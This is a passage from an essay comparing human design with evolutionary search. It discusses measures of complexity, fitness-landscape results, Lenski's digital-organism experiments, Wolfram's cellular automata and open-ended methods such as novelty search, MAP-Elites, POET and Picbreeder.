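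One reason is that extra mechanisms take up space and money, and appear wasteful until something goes wrong. Sussman adds that they make it harder to prove that a system is correct. Proofs are usually easier for a specialised part in restricted circumstances than for a general one, so requiring programmers to prove everything encourages them to make parts as specialised as possible. He wants an autopilot to try to fly a damaged aircraft even if nobody has proved that it can. He still considers proofs essential for some critical components. The seL4 kernel, where one small addition upset proofs throughout the system, illustrates his concern.

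Engineers can build in degeneracy if they accept the extra work. Sussman suggests running several independently written procedures for the same task and comparing their answers. The benefit is limited because people tend to make the same mistakes. Schulte and colleagues cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separate teams wrote programs for an identical task and their errors were correlated. Random changes might produce more varied programs. Schulte and colleagues planted 15 bugs in one program and picked ten altered versions that each fixed one of them. Together, the ten versions fixed an average of 1.7 different bugs, compared with one if they had all fixed the same bug. That is an improvement, but far from ten independent solutions.

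Evolutionary search does not automatically produce degeneracy either. An organism's ancestors survived droughts, infections, injuries and changes of diet, so selection repeatedly favoured those with another way to stay alive. A program evolved on a computer usually faces the same few tests in every generation. If none of these tests disables a part or changes the conditions, a backup mechanism does not raise the program's score, so selection does not favour keeping it.

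## Complexity: how far each process can go

Jurvetson claims that design has "conquered only simple problems so far", while evolution can produce complexity beyond anything it started from. In his MIT Technology Review essay, his only evidence for the first claim is that Microsoft Word is larger than the human genome. He seems to mean that Word contains more code than the genome but does much less.

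The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each is one of four possible letters and so takes two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Whether Microsoft Word was larger than this in 2006 depends on whether we count only the program or also the fonts, dictionaries and shared files that came with it. The figure for the genome is just as uncertain, because less than 2% of it encodes proteins and about half consists of repeated sequences, which a computer could store in much less space. Both also depend on other systems, since Word needs an operating system and a genome needs a living cell.

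The length of a genome or program is a poor guide to how organised the system is. An onion's genome is about five times as long as a human's, and Langdon's evolved Fibonacci programs were mostly padding. In the simulations in *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning*, virtual organisms evolved more and more body segments while their genomes repeatedly grew and shrank, with no clear relation between genome length and the number of segments.

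Length is also a poor guide to how hard a problem was to solve. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. If a problem can be stated briefly, its best solution can be described briefly too, as "the best solution to this problem". For example, a short program could find the smallest network that sorts 16 numbers by trying every list of comparisons, shortest first. The program would take an extremely long time to run, but because it is short, the solution to this very hard problem has very low Kolmogorov complexity.

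### Better measures of complexity

In *Evolution and Complexity*, Miconi (2008) distinguishes two kinds of complexity. *Descriptive complexity* is the amount of information needed to describe an object. In an example he borrows from Richard Dawkins, a book about a crab would be longer than an equally detailed book about a millipede, because the millipede book could describe one segment and add that the others are much the same. But by this measure, a pile of rubble is more complex than a brick wall. Complete disorder has the highest descriptive complexity, so this can't be the quality that impresses people about an eye or an aircraft.

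*Functional complexity* is the descriptive complexity of a system whose parts work together to produce some result, which excludes the rubble. Researchers can estimate it by disabling the parts one at a time and counting those the function depends on. This method misses backups: if two computers can each fly an aircraft alone, disabling either one has no effect, so neither is counted. The measure also doesn't reflect how useful the result is, so a contraption that cracks an egg with forty pulleys counts as more complex than a spoon. Miconi accepts this because he wants to measure how a system works, not what it achieves.

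In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed a measure based on the task a sequence performs. If a fraction F of all possible sequences can do a task at least to a given standard, the task requires −log₂ F bits of *functional information*. The less likely a random sequence is to succeed, the more bits the task requires. One in ten random DNA sequences shows some promoter activity, so that task requires 3.3 bits, while matching one specific 100-bit string requires 100. The measure can't be calculated for flying or thinking, because nobody can count what fraction of all possible arrangements of matter would do either.

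None of these measures gives a practical way to rank the complexity of Word and a human being. But a human body has trillions of cells, each depending on thousands of kinds of protein working together, and Word has nothing comparable. So Jurvetson was right that evolution has produced the more complex system, although his comparison doesn't show it.

Evolution doesn't necessarily favour complexity. Most organisms are still single cells, and parasites often become simpler than their ancestors. Miconi argues that the rise in maximum complexity is a *passive trend*, which needs no general bias towards greater complexity. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum complexity, and each is equally likely to move up or down at every step but can't go below the minimum. After 10,000 steps, the average lineage will be about 80 steps above the minimum and the highest well over 300, while some will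 be back at the minimum.

A random walk can explain why maximum complexity rises, but random changes alone would mostly produce systems that don't work. Selection matters because working systems tend to resemble other working systems. Miconi notes that randomly altering a working clock is much more likely to produce another working clock than randomly assembling gears is.

### Building on useful intermediates

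The 100-bit search was fast because it kept partial successes. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) describes how Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens applied the same argument to a species that has to change L genes. Suppose each gene has a 1 in K chance per round of getting the right mutation. If all the right mutations had to arrive in the same round, the wait would be about K^L rounds. If selection keeps each one as it arrives, the wait is roughly K × ln L rounds. With K = 40 and L = 20,000, selection shortens the wait from a number of rounds with more than 32,000 digits to about 400 rounds.

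Both calculations assume that every correct change is useful by itself, but many parts of a complex organ are useless until the others are present. Darwin answered that the intermediate stages were useful for something, though not necessarily for what the organ does now.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested this idea with digital organisms, whose full ancestry they could record. The ancestor was a program of 50 instructions, 15 of which copied the program while the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors could delete an instruction, insert a new one or replace one with another, and there were 26 kinds of instruction. Organisms that performed certain logical operations on numbers received extra energy, which let them run faster and leave more offspring.

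The hardest operation, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the data. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. They multiplied an organism's energy by 32 as a reward for performing EQU, and by between 2 and 16 for each of eight simpler operations. Each population had 3,600 organisms and evolved for about 16,000 generations.

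| Operations that earned extra energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler ones | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, about 21 million each compared with 12 million in the first row. No particular intermediate was necessary, because EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 ways to leave out one or two of the simpler operations.

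In one population that the researchers traced in detail, the first organism to perform EQU came 111 mutational steps after the ancestor. It had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler operations. The mutation just before the final one had been very harmful, because it stopped the organism from performing NAND, a rewarded operation. But when the researchers reversed that mutation in the organism that performed EQU, EQU disappeared. Evolution can therefore reach a complex function through a mutation that is harmful when it first appears.

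Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding a convenient series of steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer to whether the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often natural environments reward a suitable series of steps. The experiment also gives no evidence that evolution can go further than design, since a person can write EQU in 19 instructions and the evolved versions typically used about 28.

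### Conflicts between parts

Partial successes can also lead to a dead end, because a change that improves one part of a system may harm another. For example, if switch A works best when it matches B, B when it matches C, and C when it differs from A, no setting satisfies all three.

In the late 1980s Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues studied such conflicts with the *NK model*. In the model, a system has N parts, each in one of two states. Each part's contribution to fitness is a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on its own state and the states of K others. The system's fitness is the average of these contributions.

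If K is zero, the parts don't affect one another. Each can settle into the better of its two states, and the system reaches an average fitness of about 0.67, however large it is. At the other extreme, every part depends on all the others, so changing any one of them replaces every part's contribution with a new random number. A system is at a local peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours, which here has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With 100 parts there are about 10^28 such peaks. A typical one has a fitness of only 0.57, compared with 0.5 for a random system. With 10,000 parts, the fitness of a typical peak falls to 0.51.

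Kauffman called this a complexity catastrophe. It happens only if the number of conflicts per part grows with the size of the system. If each part depends on only a handful of others, however large the system is, the peaks stay well above average. Modules can keep conflicts low in this way, but simulated evolution often fails to produce them. Engineers face the same conflicts, and the model gives no reason to expect them to find a better compromise unless they know something about how the parts interact.

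### Flat landscapes

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) models how long evolution takes to find a gene with an entirely new function. In the main model, a sequence performs the function if it is similar enough to a target sequence. All other sequences are equally fit, so the sequence drifts at random until it is close enough to the target.

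Drift usually leads away from the target. In a sequence of 1,000 DNA letters of which 500 match the target, a random mutation has a 1 in 2 chance of hitting a correct letter and spoiling it. It also has a 1 in 2 chance of hitting a wrong letter, but only one of the three possible replacements is right, so the chance of an improvement is 1 in 6. Mutations are therefore three times as likely to make the match worse as to make it better. The two chances are equal when three quarters of the letters are wrong, as in a typical random sequence. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that if the target region doesn't extend to sequences with that many wrong letters, the expected search time grows exponentially with sequence length.

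Even if matching half the letters of a 1,000-letter target sequence were good enough, only about one sequence in 10^64 would qualify. Fast-dividing bacteria could have had at most about 10^14 generations in 3.5 billion years. If 10^30 of them, roughly the number alive today, had each tried a new sequence in every generation, they would still have covered only 10^44 sequences.

The proposed solution is a *regeneration process*, in which a mechanism such as gene duplication keeps producing sequences that are only a few mutations away from the target. Most of these copies drift away from the target, but new ones replace them. If a copy of 1,000 letters is three mutations away, the chance that its next three mutations are all correct is 6/3,000³, or about 1 in 4.5 billion. Large populations of bacteria could produce enough copies for one to reach the target.

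In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the evolutionary biologist Claus Wilke objected that the exponential times follow from assuming a flat landscape. On a smooth landscape with one peak, the search is very fast. He thought the argument was close to a tautology, that evolution succeeds where the landscape allows it to, and said that only evidence can show what natural landscapes are like. As evidence that evolution can find useful things, he cited Lenski's digital organisms and an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

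Wilke is right that the theorem can't show that natural evolution is slow. It still indicates that when intermediate steps bring no benefit, a search needs a starting point near the target and many attempts from there. The digital organisms rewarded only for EQU had neither, and all 50 populations failed to evolve it. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* suggests that a search can also succeed by switching to a different type of solution. Some search problems get harder as they grow until the search makes this switch, and then they get easier. The paper argues that the origin of complex cells was a transition of this kind.

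### Climbs that take too long

A search can also fail when every step leads uphill and there is only one peak, because the path to the peak can be too long. Suppose the eight strings of three bits score from 0 to 7 in this order: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each string differs from the next by one bit, so a search could climb through all eight. The same construction with 100 bits has an uphill path of more than 10^30 steps. Not every search would take the long path, though. In the three-bit example, a search that always takes the steepest step would go directly from 000 to the peak at 100 by changing the first bit.

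*When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) describes a broader class of landscapes that have a single peak and a short path to it from everywhere, but on which uphill searches can still take exponentially long. Other landscapes have no such short path. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) constructed one on which every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. Its variables interact sparsely, in a chain of groups of eight, and an algorithm that uses this structure can find the best solution quickly, even though no uphill search from that starting point can.

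Sparse interactions do limit the length of uphill paths if they are sparse enough. Kaznatcheev and Volgering cite a proof that when n variables interact only in pairs and the map of these pairs has no loops, no uphill path can be longer than n(n + 1)/2 steps, which is 5,050 steps for 100 variables.

*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) argues that such landscapes may limit living things too. An earlier paper, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), gives a more general limit. It concerns PLS, the class of problems where the goal is to find a solution that no neighbouring solution beats. If some of these problems have no fast algorithm, as most researchers believe, then no evolutionary process, even one that sometimes goes downhill, can quickly reach a local peak on every NK landscape with K = 2.

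These results are about the worst case. Mathematicians construct hard landscapes deliberately, and Kaznatcheev considers their frequency in nature an open empirical question. The results also limit only how soon evolution reaches a peak. A population on an exponentially long climb keeps improving, so he thinks hard landscapes could allow evolution to continue indefinitely.

### Wolfram's objection and his later experiment

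In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that selection contributes little to biological complexity. Predicting what a known program will do can be hard, he argued, and finding a program that produces a desired behaviour is much harder. Natural selection has to find mutations that improve behaviour, so he expected it to succeed only with simple features. He thought this largely explained why organisms consist of separate organs, each simple enough for selection to adjust. As evidence, he reported that his many step-by-step searches for programs with specified complex behaviour had all failed, and that he had always gone back to exhaustive or random search.

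In 2024 Wolfram tried a simpler experiment, which he describes in the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*. He used three-colour cellular automata, relatives of Rule 30 that build a pattern row by row. Each rule's score was the number of rows its pattern lasted before dying out, or zero if it never died out. Each rule had 26 entries, and each mutation changed one. He started from a rule whose patterns died immediately and kept every mutation that didn't lower the score. The search regularly found intricate patterns that lasted more than 100 rows, and one lasted 723. He had not expected this to work, and wrote that he could have done the experiment forty years earlier.

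The search did not always succeed. The Wolfram Institute's *Foundations of Biological Evolution* mapped every path that such a search could take through a smaller family of rules. These paths reached 2,407 different patterns, and for 984 of them no single mutation led to anything better. The longest-lived pattern lasted 308 rows, but fewer than one in 10,000 random sequences of mutations reached it. Wright (2022) likewise concluded in *Evolving Complexity is Hard* that evolutionary searches have trouble finding programs with complex behaviour.

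Wolfram's experiment refutes his claim that selection can't work with complex behaviour, at least for this kind of score. He still credits most of the complexity to computation rather than selection, because simple rules readily produce complicated patterns and selection only picks among them. He has a point about the automata. Their patterns look elaborate but have very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a rule with 26 three-way entries takes only about 41 bits to write down. EQU is a better test of functional complexity, since dozens of instructions had to work together to produce one correct answer. It evolved 23 times when selection favoured intermediate steps, and never without that selection.

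### What limits design

Designers have to predict what parts will do together, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 1,000 parts form almost 500,000. The 150,000 sub-system modules of the Boeing 777 form about 11 billion pairs, not counting interactions among three or more modules.

Boeing's engineers managed this by keeping most of those pairs from interacting. Csete and Doyle attribute this kind of success to *protocols*, the rules for how modules may connect. In Lego, the protocol is the snap that joins two bricks. Anyone who designs a new brick with the standard snap knows it will fit all the others without examining them. If each module in the aircraft dealt with only ten others, the engineers would have to understand 750,000 connections, which thousands of people can divide among themselves.

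The 777 is complex, with about 1,000 computers that can automate all of its functions. According to Csete and Doyle, engineers recorded nearly a human genome's worth of data per minute about its internal state during final testing. The aircraft entered service in 1995, so Jurvetson's claim that design had conquered only simple problems was already false when he made it. It would be more accurate to say that design succeeds with complicated problems when people can divide them into parts and control how the parts interact.

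Living cells are much harder to divide in this way. In 2016 Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues reported an attempt to build a bacterium with as few genes as possible. Their first designs relied mainly on what biologists already knew about the genes, and none produced a living cell. They succeeded only after disrupting genes at random to learn which ones the cell needed. The finished genome had 473 genes, and the researchers didn't know what 149 of them did. The researchers could remove parts from an evolved cell by trial and error, but they didn't understand it well enough to specify one from scratch.

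### Flight: one problem with two kinds of solution

The best way to compare the two processes is on a problem both have solved, such as flight. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals and ten machines by the distance each travels per unit of energy. It also multiplies that distance by the flier's mass to show how efficiently each moves weight.

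| Flier | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross, a human-powered aircraft | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar aircraft | 111.7 | 1,490 |

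The butterfly easily wins on distance, largely because it weighs about half a gram. On the measure that accounts for mass, AI Impacts originally found that the albatross was about two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, the 747. In 2022 it added the Zephyr, a machine about 50 times as efficient as the albatross.

The Zephyr's figure is misleading. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 km the aircraft flew in 26 days by the energy in one full battery charge, although its solar panels supplied energy throughout the flight. If the batteries went through one full charge a day, the result falls from 111.7 to about 4.3, and even this leaves out the sunlight that powered the motors directly. AI Impacts also left out the energy that the albatross gets from the wind. Once we allow for these omissions, the data don't clearly show which is more efficient.

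Neither bird wings nor airliners were shaped by these measures alone. A University of Bristol study, described in Gizmodo's *Birds Never Evolved Perfect Wings, Study Finds*, concluded that most bird wings are good enough for flight but not optimal. Even the albatross's wings are not optimal, probably because it also has to land. Airliners also have to be fast and carry passengers.

Design and evolution obey the same physics and can produce similar results. Csete and Doyle show a chart of cruising speed against mass for fliers from fruit flies to jumbo jets. Theory predicts that speed increases with the sixth root of mass, so a flier a million times as heavy should be ten times as fast. Birds, insects and aircraft all lie fairly close to that line. But this kind of performance reveals little about complexity, since a toy glider and a 777 can fit the same curve.

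### Why genomes have so many connections

Evolved systems may be more complex than their tasks require. In *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?*, Frank (2017) observes that the networks controlling genes in complex organisms have far more connections than an engineer following classical control theory would use. For example, hundreds of genetic variants affect human height, and many mechanisms influence how active each gene is. He offers three possible explanations.

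One explanation is that the extra connections accumulated by accident. A new connection that has almost no effect can spread by chance. Once many have spread, their combined effect becomes noticeable, and selection adjusts the rest of the network to compensate. Removing them would then do harm, although the organism would have been no worse off if they had never appeared. Chance matters more in small populations, so this explanation predicts that bacteria, which have enormous ones, should have leaner networks than animals. The neat circuits Alon found in *E. coli* fit this prediction, but bacteria may also be under more pressure to keep their genomes short so they can divide quickly.

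Another possibility is that extra connections make a trait more reliable. If a trait depends on the average of n independent influences, each with variance σ², its own variance is σ²/n. With ten influences in place of one, random errors are about a third as large. But selection then acts less strongly to keep each influence accurate, and all ten can deteriorate until their errors are about three times as large as the original's. The trait is then no more reliable than it was at the start, and losing nine of the ten influences would make it much worse. Frank compares this process to a ratchet, because the network can easily gain connections but can't easily lose them.

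The third explanation is that dense wiring makes a system easier to improve. When hundreds of connections affect a trait, changing one of them usually makes only a small difference. This smooths the fitness landscape, so natural selection can adjust the trait gradually. Frank sees a parallel in deep neural networks, which also have dense connections and learn by small adjustments. Engineers often found by trial and error which changes to these networks prevented learning from getting stuck, and he suspects that many of those changes worked by smoothing the landscape.

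If Frank's first two explanations are right, much of the complexity of gene networks has little to do with how hard their tasks are, and an engineer could in principle do the same job with far fewer connections. If the third is right, a simpler network might work just as well but adapt more slowly. Frank doesn't test these explanations against one another, and he concedes that biologists know too little about real gene networks to measure how their wiring affects the slope.

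## Open-ended search: evolution without a fixed goal

The searches that got stuck on local peaks or drifted across flat landscapes were all following a score fixed in advance. Such a search has nothing left to improve once it reaches the best possible score, as when the (1+1) program matches its 100 bits. Natural evolution has no final target. Organisms have to survive and reproduce, but what that takes keeps changing as other organisms evolve, and new forms have kept appearing for nearly four billion years. *Open-ended search* means search that keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal. If Jurvetson was right that evolution can go far beyond anything it started from, open-endedness, which most evolutionary algorithms lack, may be the reason.

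### A definition that depends on the observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) replaces "new and interesting", which is too vague to test, with a definition based on what an observer can predict. Under this definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer exactly when that observer finds its successive artifacts "both novel and learnable". An artifact can be a picture, an organism, a game strategy or anything else the system produces.

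The observer sees the first t artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction, on a measure that the observer chose beforehand, and let E[ℓ(t, T)] be its average over any randomness in the system. The two conditions are:

- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However far ahead the observer looks, something even harder to predict comes later.
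- *Learnability*: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because no frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the observer may keep being surprised, but the system fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

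The conditions are easier to meet than they seem. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right every second, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The best forecast of its position at time T is its last observed position, at time t, and the average squared error of that forecast is T − t, the number of seconds between the two. The error grows as T increases, so the marker's path is novel, and shrinks as t increases, so the path is learnable. The marker is therefore open-ended for anyone who measures error this way. Hughes and colleagues let the observer's choice of measure determine what is interesting, so they could reply that nobody would care about this measure. But the example shows that a process can produce endless novelty in their sense without becoming more complex or useful.

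Finite games are a harder case. AlphaGo, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go partly by playing against itself, is one of the paper's main examples of an open-ended system. Expert players can learn from one version and still lose to later ones. Strictly, though, AlphaGo can't keep producing novelty for ever, because Go has a finite number of strategies. Among those that ever appear, one is the hardest for a fixed forecast to predict, and nothing that comes after it can be harder. This limit hardly matters in practice, because Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon for such cases, so that a system can be open-ended for a month or a century without being so for ever.

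Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaGo's games, while an average player would eventually stop learning from them. Open-endedness also does not guarantee thoroughness. Other researchers have found strategies that beat programs like AlphaGo and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

Hughes and colleagues describe biological evolution as an open-ended system but don't test whether it meets their definition. It plausibly produces novelty, since an observer who had seen only early bacteria would find fish hard to predict and parrots harder still. It is plausibly learnable too, because organisms inherit most of their features. However, strict learnability requires every extra observation to improve prediction, and it is doubtful that evolution meets this condition. An observer who had seen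 a hundred million years of large dinosaurs might have been no better at predicting the mammals that followed. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker condition, that extra observations help with high probability. Evolution probably meets it, though nobody can check whether it will do so forever.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that even when a search is meant to solve a particular problem, ignoring the goal can be the best way to reach it. Their reason is *deception*, which occurs when improving the score leads the search away from the solution. Someone stuck in a Chinese finger trap, for example, can't escape by pulling their fingers apart and has to push them further in first. A score for how far apart the fingers are would penalise this necessary step.

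They had introduced their alternative, *novelty search*, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). It works like an ordinary evolutionary algorithm except in how it chooses parents:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour with a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the place where it ends up.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of past ones.
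3. Calculate the average distance to them. This is the candidate's novelty score.
4. Add candidates with a high enough score to the archive, so that later candidates earn little by repeating them.
5. Breed from the most novel candidates and go back to step 1. Stop if one of them happens to solve the problem.

*NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining this method with goal-directed search, gives the score as a formula:

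ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + ... + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest behaviours. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops where many others have stopped, with neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, scores 2. One that stops in an unexplored corridor, with neighbours 30, 35 and 40 units away, scores 35.

In the best-known test, simulated wheeled robots had to get through a maze with a dead end close to the goal but separated from it by a wall. Goal-directed evolution scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal in a straight line. This drew the population into the dead end, where any robot that started to back out scored worse. Under novelty search, the more robots finished in the dead end, the less each scored for finishing there. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, the researchers ran each method 40 times. Novelty search solved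 the maze in 39 runs and goal-directed search in three. Choosing parents at random solved it in four, so selecting for straight-line distance did no better than chance.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot, and those evolved with novelty search walked significantly further. They think novelty search tends to increase complexity because there are only so many simple ways to behave. In a maze, for example, the archive soon fills with robots that hit the first wall, and after that a robot has to steer around the wall to do anything new. This is a version of the passive trend that Miconi described, in which complexity rises because it has more room to rise than to fall.

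The method still depends on human knowledge. Whoever chose to describe a robot's behaviour by its final position already knew that solving a maze means reaching a particular place. If they had used the number of wheel turns instead, the archive could have filled with robots spinning on the spot at different speeds.

### Keeping the best of each kind

The main objection to novelty search is that most new behaviours are useless, and a large space may contain far too many of them to search through. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, robots could keep scoring as novel by wandering further into the empty space outside, and both novelty search and objective-based search nearly always failed. Novelty search still solved the enclosed maze when they described each robot's behaviour with many more numbers, so a large space does not always make it fail. It struggles when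 novelty that is easy to reach leads away from anything useful. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the method won't solve every problem.

*Quality-diversity* methods reward candidates for being good as well as different, but compare each candidate only with others of its kind. The simplest is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. Its users choose a few features of behaviour and divide the possible values into a grid of cells. The program copies a candidate from a random occupied cell, mutates the copy, tests it, and works out which cell it belongs in. The program puts the new candidate in that cell if the cell is empty or if the new candidate is better than the one already there, which it replaces.

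This protects useful intermediates. A slow robot with an unusual gait would lose to a fast runner in an ordinary genetic algorithm, but here it competes only with robots that walk in a similar way. If one of its offspring belongs in the runner's cell and is faster than the runner, it replaces the runner. A search for speed alone would have discarded the line of descent that produced this improvement.

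Cully, Clune and Mouret used the method in 2015 to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The features were the share of time that each leg touched the ground. Each leg had five possible values, which made 5^6 = 15,625 cells, and the search filled about 13,000 of them with gaits in simulation. When the researchers broke a leg of the real robot, it tried promising gaits from this collection and usually found a working one in less than two minutes. The gaits overlapped in function but worked in different ways, which is degeneracy in Whitacre's sense. Evolutionary search produced it here because the researchers had selected for variety.

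The grid limits the method, however. Six features with five values each are manageable, but 20 would require about 10^14 cells. People also have to choose the features, and once each cell contains the best candidate it can have, the search is over.

### Why artificial worlds run out of novelty

Researchers in *artificial life* study lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media, and many have tried to build worlds where evolution never stops producing new forms. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying program of 80 instructions into a simulated computer called Tierra and let it mutate. Parasites soon evolved, some only 45 instructions long, that copied themselves by running their neighbours' code. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. Major innovations then became less frequent. In 1998 Bedau, Snyder and Packard compared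 two other artificial worlds with the fossil record and found sustained growth in new, lasting forms only in the fossils.

One reason novelty levels off is that the simulated world contains a limited number of challenges. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a range of 25 billion simulated tasks, kept surprising observers with new abilities, but Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty began to level off after about a month. They attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the limited size of the agent's network.

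POET, a system from 2019, was designed to avoid this by evolving the challenges as well. It pairs simulated walkers with obstacle courses, mutates the courses, and occasionally tests each walker on other walkers' courses. Some walkers eventually mastered courses that direct training could not solve, because they had learned the necessary skills on other courses. But POET describes each course with a fixed set of numbers, so it runs out of new challenges once its walkers can cross every terrain those numbers can express.

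Competing populations can present each other with new challenges as they evolve, as Hillis's sorting networks and test cases did, but Lehman and Stanley list three ways in which such arms races commonly end. Both sides may settle into a mediocre stalemate. They may cycle through the same strategies, as players of rock-paper-scissors would if each always switched to whatever beat the other's last move. Or one side may get so far ahead that the other loses every contest, so selection can no longer favor the losing side's better members.

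Living things create new ways for other living things to survive. Trees gave woodpeckers a place to live, and old woodpecker holes give owls a place to nest. In 2014, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed this as one of four conditions necessary for open-ended evolution. The others are that organisms must meet some minimum requirement before they can reproduce, that they decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and that the way the system encodes them sets no limit on their complexity. The last condition is especially hard to satisfy in a computer simulation, because memory is finite and somebody has to write the rules.

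### Programs that evolved their own copying

Ray wrote Tierra's first program to copy itself. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started instead from 524,288 random 32-byte programs. The system had no command for reproduction. It joined two programs end to end, ran the combined code, and cut the result in half. A program multiplied only if its instructions happened to overwrite its partner with a copy of itself.

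The researchers divided the population into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic or cubic function. A program that gave correct answers for three sample inputs raised its chance of an interaction from 30% to as much as 100%, but it benefited only if its copying code also worked.

Self-copying programs appeared reliably, but the first successful type copied itself two bytes at a time without a loop, which took up all 32 of its bytes. As it spread, the population could solve fewer tasks. A later type used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. It needed only a few bytes and survived mutations better, and code for the tasks filled the free space. This type also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly.

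Solving the harder tasks depended on exchange between the groups. With no exchange, no group got beyond first-order polynomials. When 5% of interactions were with partners from the whole population, solutions to easy tasks spread and became starting points for harder ones, but a rate of 50% spoiled this effect. The researchers also gave the entire population a single task at a time, so 32 times as many programs worked on it. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, and partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. In another test, the researchers set tasks one after another. Going from easy to hard, the order that seems sensible to people, worked less well than following a route that successful lineages had commonly taken.

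This is good evidence that including a variety of problems can get a search past obstacles that stop it when there is only one problem. It is weaker evidence for the value of letting everything evolve. When Cicala and colleagues replaced the evolved copying with a built-in copy command, the populations solved more of the harder tasks, although their lineages took less varied routes. The system also isn't open-ended over long periods, because it has a fixed list of tasks and only 32 bytes to solve them in.

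### Two networks that draw the same skull

Open-ended search may also affect how a system works inside. The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 to about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked favourites as parents for the next 15. Anyone could publish a result, and others could continue breeding from it. The site set no target, so a visitor whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could decide to breed teapots.

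A small neural network draws each picture by computing the colour of every point from the point's coordinates and its distance from the centre. Researchers can plot the output of any neuron inside the network as an image in the same way, to see what it contributes. Some neurons apply a bell-shaped function such as 2e^(−x²) − 1, which has the same value for x and −x. If x is the horizontal position, anything built on such a neuron alone has left-right symmetry. Breeding started with very small networks, and mutations changed the weights and occasionally added neurons or connections.

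In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined a Picbreeder network that draws a skull. They rewrote it as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same calculation. They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights to reproduce the skull, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 points of the picture. The skulls drawn by the two networks look identical.

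The two networks are very different internally. The bred network contains only 24 distinct patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has many more patterns, most of them irregular, and none of its 12 inner layers represents the two sides of the skull as symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure *fractured*, because it encodes one idea several times in unconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because features that ought to vary separately affect one another. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*. They compare the two to software in which one programmer writes a routine once and reuses it, while another pastes slightly different copies throughout the code.

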